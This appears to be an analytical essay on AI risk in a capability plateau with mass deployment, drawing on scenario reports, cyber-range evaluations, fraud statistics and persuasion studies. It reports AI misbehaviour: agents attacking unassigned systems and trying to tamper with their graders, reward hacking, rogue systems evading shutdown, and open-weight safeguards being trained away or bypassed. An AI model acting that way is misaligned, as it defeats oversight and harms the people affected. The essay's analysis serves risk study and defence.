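# AI safety and governance if capabilities level off while deployment keeps growing

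## What a plateau with mass deployment would look like

A capability plateau is a period of years in which the best individual AI models become only slightly more capable, whatever the cause. Mass deployment is the use of AI with very many copies running at once, many of them acting without step-by-step human direction. The two could coincide if developers stop producing much stronger models while companies, governments and private users keep finding work for the models they already have, until hundreds of millions or billions of copies are running. Research on AI safety and AI governance (the rules and institutions that constrain how people build and use AI) has often focused on future models stronger than any that exist today. In a plateau with mass deployment, society would know the models fairly well but would have no experience with them in such numbers and roles.

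No such plateau was visible in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still found that "everything is happening faster". Amodei is not a neutral source, since his company sells such models, but outside measurements from earlier in the year, discussed below, also show steep gains.

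The case for planning for a plateau anyway is that AI progress is hard to forecast. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four possible scenarios for AI by 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They could not rule out any of them on evidence up to October 2025, and they declined to assign probabilities.

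### What one model can do, and how many copies run

The term "AI progress" often covers two variables that would diverge in a plateau. One is the ability of a single model. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The best-known figures come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and mostly concern software, where a program can check the result. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of planning scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), cautions that such a figure describes partial reliability on one kind of task and does not imply the same autonomy in messier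 work.

The other variable is how many instances run and how much autonomy they have. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a single model can have millions running at once. When an instance drafts a letter in a chat window, a person reads it before anything happens. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. It can send the letter or make a payment by itself. The number of instances is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they are permitted to do and how often a person checks their work.

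Even if models stop improving, deploying more agents can lead to more serious incidents. Let N be the number of agents, k the number of tasks each completes in a day, and p the chance that a task ends in serious damage. The expected number of serious incidents a day is N × k × p. To use invented numbers, if 100 million agents each complete ten tasks a day and p is one in a million, the expected number is 1,000 incidents a day. With a billion agents running the same model, it is 10,000. Better engineering could lower p, and operators could raise it by giving agents access to more valuable accounts.

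GO-Science expects that even a marked slowdown would leave room for gains from integrating models into products better. A model whose scores have stopped rising when tested alone may still do more once someone connects it to a company's databases or has several instances check one another. This makes the definition of a plateau less exact, and it means the effects of AI could keep changing for years after the models have stopped improving much.

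### Why progress might stop, and what deployment would do then

The cause of a plateau matters because different causes leave different amounts of money, hardware and caution behind for deployment.

Technical limits could cause a plateau. For over a decade, models became predictably more capable as developers increased the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and the computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these laws describe past data and don't guarantee that the pattern will continue. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes one way it could end. In that scenario, developers use up the good text on the internet, and artificial data prove a costly and poor substitute. They turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model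 attempts tasks and an automatic checker rewards success. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the answer. Elsewhere, each field needs its own checker, and models learn to fool the checker instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

A plateau of this kind would probably hurt deployment least. Companies would still have capital and chips, and could shift both from training new models to running existing ones. Hobbs and colleagues note that a technical stall could coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance. In CFG's story, developers also compress strong models to run offline on phones and laptops, which multiplies the instances and puts many of them where no developer can monitor them. Customers who no longer expect a much better model within six months also have more reason to build business processes around the present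 one.

However, the limits that stop progress may also keep agents unreliable. CFG assumes they do. Its agents lose track in long workflows, and integrating them meaningfully into complex businesses takes years of customisation, security review and staff training. So a technical plateau favours mass deployment only if agents are by then capable enough to do useful work unattended.

Progress could also stop because nobody will pay for more. According to figures Hobbs and colleagues cite, the cost of the computing power for training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Investors will fund that growth only while they expect a return. In CFG's version, a trade war and a recession make them less enthusiastic just as the applications disappoint. Start-ups fail, as do many of the firms that would have brought AI to customers.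 But the data centres that investors have already paid for remain, and demand for running models keeps growing through the downturn.

GO-Science's scenario "Slow Burn" follows a similar sequence. A market correction in 2028 reduces credit and business investment, the large technology companies survive it, and by 2030 developers compete on price and concentrate on turning existing models into products. Deployment suffers at first and then gets cheaper. The lasting damage may be to safety research, which the investment cutbacks also constrain in both of GO-Science's slow-progress scenarios. A plateau that began with a crash could therefore bring many more agents and fewer people studying how they fail.

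The causation can also run the other way. In GO-Science's "Open Frontier", businesses find that they do not need the most expensive systems and move to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. That shift lowers the valuations of frontier developers and sets off the correction. Progress in this scenario slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Adoption continues despite the shortage because the open-weight models that are spreading need less computing power.

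A deliberate slowdown would differ from both, and it is the only cause that had something like a first trial in 2026. In September, Amodei asked the industry to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting" training and that progress would still seem fast, so his proposal falls well short of a plateau. In November, he called a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", while proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors.

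Anthropic's own measures were fairly short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused model launches, and it planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger ones. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from expanding capabilities to security, monitoring and safeguards teams, and more than 100 other staff were to follow.

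Pacing of this kind restrains training and new releases, so customers keep using the models they already have. Safety teams grow during the slowdown, whereas a crash would shrink them. Investors would not obviously leave either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, two months after its chief executive had called for a slower pace. That is weak evidence, because he announced the delay eleven days after the listing, and a six-week delay is too short to show how investors would react to a six-year one.

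A deliberate slowdown could also affect public releases more than research. Elon Musk, whose company also trains frontier models, thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that firms could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If firms did that, everyone else would see capabilities level off while deployment grew, even though a few developers privately held much stronger models. The plateau could then end suddenly if one of them decided to release its model.

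### A ceiling that moves: the OECD's "Progress Stalls"

Hobbs and colleagues give the most explicit account of a plateau. In their scenario "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Developers have made them easier to use and built them into more applications, and adoption has continued. The systems know a great deal and handle some university-level mathematics, but they still invent facts, learn little after training and lose coherence on long tasks. People must write detailed prompts, supply context and review the output. The paper compares this plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison also applies to deployment, though the paper does not take it that far. Air travel kept growing for decades after aircraft stopped getting faster, and much of aviation's effect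 on cities, disease and the climate came from the number of flights.

To quantify the plateau, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that progress would end when systems could complete tasks twice as long as those they managed in 2025, at a 50% success rate. The resulting ceilings vary widely: about four hours for software, three hours for mathematics, four minutes for navigating real websites and three minutes for using a computer to reach a specific goal.

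AI models had passed the four-hour software ceiling before the paper appeared. METR's January 2026 table gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. METR corrected its modelling in March, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, but even the full correction would leave 256 minutes, still above four hours. METR gave the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, and GO-Science uses that figure for the state of the art in February 2026. METR had revised its task set in the meantime, so the comparison with the OECD's baseline is not exact, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

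The paper's next scenario, "Progress Slows", is hardly better as a description of a distant future. It assumes that each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the one before, and projects that software tasks will reach two days in mid-2030. If a day means eight working hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, three quarters of that length, more than four years before then.

What counts as "moderately capable" therefore changes over time, and any claim about what plateau-era models could not do needs a date. A plateau that began in late 2025 would have stopped at models that need a person beside them, while one that began in 2027 would stop at a different level. Under GO-Science's lowest capability score, progress slows only after 2028, by which time AI systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity. Both documents describe worlds in which progress disappointed,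 but AI would be much more useful to an attacker in the GO-Science one. The low ceilings for websites and general computer use deserve separate tracking, since they bear most directly on agents that act on the open internet, and a jump in software performance is only weak evidence about them.

The OECD paper also includes a variant, "Simple AI Agents", that is closer to mass deployment than its main scenario. In it, developers train models to notice relevant details and assess their own progress, but the models otherwise stop improving. The score for this self-monitoring rises from 2 to 3 on the OECD's five-point scale, where 5 means roughly human level, and every other score stays the same. This is enough for agents to carry out simple computer tasks on a user's behalf with acceptable reliability, and more complex tasks in software. A fairly small improvement in one ability could therefore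 lead to a large amount of unsupervised use.

### Two endings for one plateau

CFG's scenario "Plateau" begins in mid-2025 and has progress flatten by late 2026. Actual events had diverged from it by then, so its dates are not useful as a forecast. Its ending, where the story branches, is more useful. In 2027, a fictional leading company stakes everything on a training run with five times the computing power of any previous public model.

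In the ending called "A bright winter", the run yields only modest gains. AI shares crash, but people keep using AI. Coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each attract tens of millions of users. Cybercrime rises, but large enterprises and essential services also use AI in their defences. People have time to adapt. Doctors learn to cross-check diagnostic systems' recommendations, and makers of scheduling assistants add hard-coded safeguards against double bookings.

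"Decentralised mayhem" begins with the opposite result. The new model works reliably over longer tasks, rivals copy the method within months, and one of them releases an open-weight model with guardrails against malicious modification. Outsiders break the guardrails in December 2027, and uncensored copies spread. Nobody can recall the model once its parameters are on the internet. A wave of automated hacking then hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments. In CFG's account, the hacking agents have only shallow insight, and they overwhelm smaller organisations with the volume of their attacks.

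The two endings do not show that openness decides how a plateau turns out, because the worse outcome has a stronger model as well as a wider release. "Decentralised mayhem" starts from a jump in capability, so it is not a pure plateau, but its account of large numbers of shallow attacks does apply to one. GO-Science is the better source for a comparison that holds capability constant.

### Equal capability, different harm

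GO-Science scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six axes, relative to what its experts considered plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 therefore still means systems substantially stronger than those of mid-2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the lowest capability score and describe what AI can do in nearly identical terms.

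| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | What a higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | Stronger frontier models |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | More developers at the frontier, stronger open-weight models |
| Security | 4 | 2 | Fewer and milder malfunctions and attacks |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | Deeper use, with more access and autonomy for AI |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | More replacement of workers |
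| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | More shared standards, steadier supply chains |

In "Slow Burn", agents sometimes delete emails or documents, and attackers sometimes hijack the agents, but the damage stays limited. Organisations restrict what the agents can access. Defenders use AI to find and repair vulnerabilities about as fast as attackers exploit them. Synthetic media still erode trust in news and elections.

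The models in "Open Frontier" are as capable as those in "Slow Burn", where the harm is minor, such as deleted emails, but they are more widely available and have more authority. Criminal groups and states run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Users remove the safeguards from open-weight models by further training, and nobody can monitor those models centrally. Operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether, and GO-Science describes rogue systems that coordinate vast numbers of instances, accumulate resources and evade shutdown.

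The two scenarios make a strong case that capability alone does not determine the amount of harm, but they are limited as evidence. GO-Science chose the scores and then wrote narratives to fit them, using workshops and peer review to test whether each combination made sense. The security score is thus an expert judgement built into the scenario, not a result derived from a model of attacks. The two worlds also differ in several other ways, including a conflict in East Asia, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in harm comes from open weights, autonomy or international rivalry. The comparison does show that informed people, asked to imagine two futures with equally capable AI, found it coherent that one would be tolerable and the other would involve serious and repeated damage.

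None of the five scenarios combines the lowest capability score with the highest adoption score. The two slow scenarios score 1 and 3 on adoption, and adoption reaches 5 only where capability has reached 3. GO-Science explains that it generally assumed stronger AI would drive wider use, because reliability builds trust and opens up new applications. That assumption is reasonable over four years but less reasonable over ten or fifteen, because organisations would have more time to fit work around tools that have stopped changing. The scenarios don't cover a long plateau with billions of instances, which would lie beyond "Open Frontier" on the adoption axis.

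### Misuse, malfunction and structural risk

The harms in these scenarios fall into three classes, which respond differently to a plateau and call for different remedies.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Examples include the ransomware gangs in "Decentralised mayhem" and the hostile states in "Slow Burn" that send persuasive agents to talk to voters. The amount of misuse depends on what the model can do for an attacker, how many attackers have access, what an attempt costs them and how well their targets defend themselves. Of these factors, a plateau holds only the model's ability roughly constant.

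Malfunction is harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it, from a deleted folder to a system that escapes its operator's control. In summer 2026, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents run by OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computers. In a plateau, agents would not become more capable, but the faults would remain until somebody corrected them, and mass deployment would increase the number of agents that have them.

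Some cases fall between misuse and malfunction. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page and exploit a weakness in an agent that makes it follow them. This counts as misuse because a person intends the harm, although the fix may have to be made in the agent.

Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, dependence and power, rather than from any one malicious user or malfunction. Amodei's list of dangers roughly matches the division into misuse, malfunction and structural risk. He names misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, loss of control of AI systems (the most severe form of malfunction), and serious economic disruption (one of several structural risks). GO-Science describes other structural risks, which could arise even if every AI system involved worked exactly as its makers and users intended. In "Slow Burn", many young people come to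 rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy, and lose some of their motivation to form relationships with people. In "Open Frontier", most countries outside the United States and Europe run their economies on Chinese systems, which gives China leverage over them.

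## Misuse when each attempt becomes cheap

If capabilities level off, the price of using a model would probably keep falling as chips improve and providers compete on price. For many crimes, whether anyone tries depends on that price.

### When an attack pays

Suppose a criminal who wants only money spends c on each attempt, which has a chance s of succeeding and a payoff V if it does. An attempt brings in s × V on average, so attacking pays when s × V > c, or when s is above the break-even success rate, c/V.

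Suppose a successful scam yields $500. If each attempt takes $5 of someone's time, the scam must fool at least 1% of the people it reaches to break even. If software makes each attempt for $0.05, it needs to fool only 0.01%. A clumsy scam that fools one person in 2,000 loses an average of $4.75 per attempt at the old cost and earns $0.20 at the new one. Over ten million attempts at the new cost, 5,000 victims lose $2.5 million, and the scammer keeps $2 million after paying for the attempts.

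By the same inequality, cheaper attempts also give criminals a reason to target people and small firms that were previously too unprofitable to target. At a fixed success rate of 1%, an attacker who spends $5 per attempt needs a payoff above $500 to make money, while one who spends $0.05 needs a payoff above only $5.

Hacking has an upfront cost because somebody has to find a flaw before anyone can exploit it. If an attacker could take $5 from each of a program's 2,000 users, nobody would spend $50,000 of expert time to earn that $10,000, but plenty of people would spend $1,000. Attackers have usually looked for one difficult flaw in a product with millions of users. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) could instead find thousands of easy flaws in products with only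 thousands of users, and then tailor the attack to each victim. Some of the attacks they tried were still too expensive to run widely, but they expected the incentive to grow as models got cheaper. That prediction doesn't depend on models becoming more capable.

The inequality implies that crime will rise as attempts get cheaper, but not by how much. AI does little to reduce the cost of laundering stolen money or the risk of arrest. Success rates would also fall as attempts multiply, since people who receive fifty scam messages a day stop answering them. So making each attempt a hundred times cheaper would not produce a hundred times as much crime. Some attackers, such as terrorist groups and intelligence services, aren't after profit. If their budgets are fixed, they would make more attempts as each one got cheaper.

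All of this is a volume effect, meaning that people do more of what they could already do. A capability effect lets someone do what they could not do at all before, as when a beginner who can't write an exploit gets a model that can. A plateau would mostly stop new capability effects from appearing at the frontier, but it would not stop existing ones from reaching more people, nor would it stop the volume effect.

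### Computer break-ins

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well frontier models can carry out attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

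A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos argued that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos seem less exceptional, but it also means that at least two companies had models with these skills.

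These ranges are easier than most real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It did conclude that, once given access, the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, which are the kind of target that becomes worth attacking when each attempt is cheap.

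Repetition also makes an imperfect model more dangerous. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Five attempts on the same real network wouldn't be independent, because a failed attack may alert the defenders. An attacker can avoid this problem by attacking five different companies once each.

AISI has also measured how quickly the price of a given skill falls. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released five months later that performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, roughly a 45-fold difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro did noticeably worse than Opus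 4.5 on The Last Ones. For routine attacks, though, the lower price would allow an increase in attempts of the same order as in the invented scam.

Cheaper computing can also help an unchanged model achieve more. AISI let its models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per range attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers gave it a larger budget on tasks it had failed. Part of that gain may be luck, since only the failures got a second try. Even so, if capabilities level off while prices fall, attackers could get further with the same model by buying longer runs.

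The best-known case outside the laboratory is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the attackers used Claude to break complex attacks into parts and to automate 80–90% of the operations. If automation saved roughly the same share of working hours, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. A group able to organise such a campaign presumably already had hackers, so Claude seems to have increased the number of attacks it could run more than the kinds of attack it could carry out. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the automation figure does not show how much the attackers stole.

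### Fraud

Labour has been a large cost in fraud, particularly in scams that need weeks of conversation. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to Alaska Native News' *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*. For the first time, the FBI separately counted complaints that involved AI. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about 4% of all losses.

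Most of that money went to investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-linked losses from these scams at $632 million, out of about $8.6 billion for all investment scams. AI-linked romance scams cost victims over $19 million, and AI-linked business email fraud cost over $30 million. The FBI thinks these numbers may be too low, which is plausible because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

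Cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion, involve work that could be automated. The scammer contacts a stranger, builds trust, introduces a fake trading platform and displays invented profits until the victim sends more money. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) quotes the FBI's finding that criminal groups in Southeast Asia largely run these schemes with the forced labour of trafficked people. The groups have to house and guard these workers, and each worker can handle only so many conversations, a limit that software removes if it can hold a passable conversation.

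The FBI's numbers don't yet show the large increase in small thefts that the cost model predicts. The average AI-linked complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This may be because people rarely report a loss of $50, in which case official statistics would leave out much of the effect. The overall trend is also inconclusive. Losses rose 26% from 2024, but an FBI agent, Keith Custer, told WMAR-2 News' *You're on a hit list* that some of the doubling over three years may reflect new reporting. Organised fraud was growing anyway, and nobody has separated AI's contribution from the rest.

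### Persuasion

Fraud and propaganda both depend on persuasion, for which the experimental evidence is unusually good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again.

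The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, received about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did. It also beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Debaters who returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

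The models' advantage came from writing more and faster, which they can already do, so a plateau would not remove it. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers forced the AI to write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the groups that number closely predicted persuasiveness. Whether the claims were true made little difference to their effect. Even the slowed-down AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of it.

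In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised giving by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers earned a deliberately generous £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages if they held one at a time. A scammer who replaced such conversations with software would save nearly all of that.

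The effects faded, however. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. A political campaign therefore has to keep reaching the same people, which is easier when contact is cheap, whereas a scammer needs to persuade someone only once.

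Campaigns may find it harder to get people into a conversation than to persuade them once it starts. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. Strangers on the internet rarely give a campaign that much attention. It is also unclear how much more persuasive messages become when they are tailored to individuals. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two findings. Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg's group found only small effects. If the small effects are typical, mass persuasion would depend more on reaching many people than on knowing each of them well.

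### Biology

Cheap access to chatbots matters much less for biological weapons, because talking to a chatbot is a small part of an attempt, which still requires a laboratory, materials and weeks of practical work. The concern in biology is mainly about capability, because a model could give a beginner skills that used to take years of training.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

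Access to AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% compared with 55.3%, though this could have been chance (P = 0.059). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the molecular cloning task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

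So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a meaningful benefit. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps. Even a 1.4-fold increase in a small probability is serious if a successful attack could kill millions of people.

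A plateau that began with mid-2025 models would therefore be fairly, though not completely, reassuring about novices. A plateau that began in 2027 would need a new trial, which would be worth running because its result would stay valid for years. By contrast, Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025, and developers had already released stronger models when the study came out in February 2026.

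### Safeguards that a plateau wears away

An attempt at misuse takes money and labour, and safeguards make it harder still. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the model's weights (its parameters), and that users can often train away the model's refusals as well. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

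Open-weight models have stayed months behind the frontier. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 4 months for the period from January 2026 to its analysis in May. On cyber tasks, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI published a cyber estimate of 6 to 7 months, listed in its *Open-weight models*, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

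While the best models keep improving, this lag gives some lasting protection. Criminals who rely on open-weight models are always several months behind, and defenders can get the stronger models first. If the best models stop improving and open-weight developers keep going, they catch up within a year or so. The strongest model available to a company's security team is then no better than the one a criminal can download. Safeguards on closed models would still stop careless or lazy users, but anyone determined could use an open-weight model instead. GO-Science's "Open Frontier" scenario describes a world in which this has largely happened.

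The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model available in 2026 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but significantly weaker than those of the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models in CAISI's comparison. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security consultant Jason Baker said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions, which is evidence of interest but not of successful attacks.

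The lag between open-weight and frontier models during rapid progress may not predict how fast the gap would close in a plateau. Open-weight developers may run short of money in a crash, or decide that their best models are too dangerous to publish. Governments could forbid some releases. But if capabilities level off because of a technical limit that everyone hits, little would keep open-weight developers from catching up. They would also have time to make the models smaller. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

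### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She accepts that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but rejects the idea of keeping dangerous models from them indefinitely.

Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so governments that want to control the most advanced models can concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But matching a level of capability that somebody has already reached gets cheaper, so a government that wants to stop novices from using AI to hack a power grid must control a growing number of people and machines. Its controls become more invasive while working less well. She compares this to an imaginary world in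 which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

She would use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these examples as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that controlling the spread of advanced systems becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that society should also work on reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

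In a plateau, the frontier becomes a fixed level of capability. Controls on the best models would then erode in the way Toner describes, and the last adaptation buffer would run out. Judging by the lags of four to seven months measured in 2026, that buffer would be too short for a hospital to replace its computer systems. Deliberate delays have been even shorter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back that model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it.

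But a plateau would also remove the situation that worries Toner most, in which several new threats arrive within a few years and society can't deal with them all. Preparation would still be useful after the buffer had run out, because the threat would be much the same in year five as in year one. Defenders could catch up, though they would suffer damage in the meantime.

### Whether offence wins

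Early results from browser security partly favour defence, even though attackers need only one success and each attempt costs them almost nothing. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

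A plateau strengthens this defence. If models keep improving, each new generation may find flaws that the last one missed, and developers have to search their code again. A model that stays the same can find only so many flaws in a given program. A software company can run it on every new version before release and fix what it finds, leaving little for an attacker who uses the same model. Longer runs find more flaws, so the company has to spend enough to match the attackers' search. But it can spread that cost over all its customers, and it knows its own code better than the attackers do.

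A software fix protects people only after it reaches their computers. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches and got working exploits for eight. It got eight more from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without giving the model the source code. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. A $1,000 exploit used against 100,000 unpatched computers would cost the attacker one cent per computer.

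Attackers already exploit newly disclosed flaws quickly. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, describes attacks on the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after the disclosure of a flaw. Attackers hit another program, Marimo, in less than ten hours. The software developer who writes as jyn argues that frontier models make it possible to find and fix vulnerabilities across the industry, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes. A plateau does little to make that easier, because deploying fixes depends on maintenance windows, old equipment and staff.

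Small organisations are in the worst position. They used to be protected partly because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. They benefit when a browser or cloud service updates itself, which is how Mozilla's fixes reached hundreds of millions of users. But they are less likely to get fixes for a specialised booking system or medical device whose maker has no security team or no longer exists. Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to turn to products like these, which have only a few thousand users.

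People disagree about open-weight models largely because they have different defenders in mind. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems can stop millions of further attacks. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about their own example, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a new defence during an attack and most hospitals don't. A long plateau would probably favour defence for large, well-maintained software after a difficult first year or two, but organisations that can't install fixes quickly could remain exposed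 for much longer.

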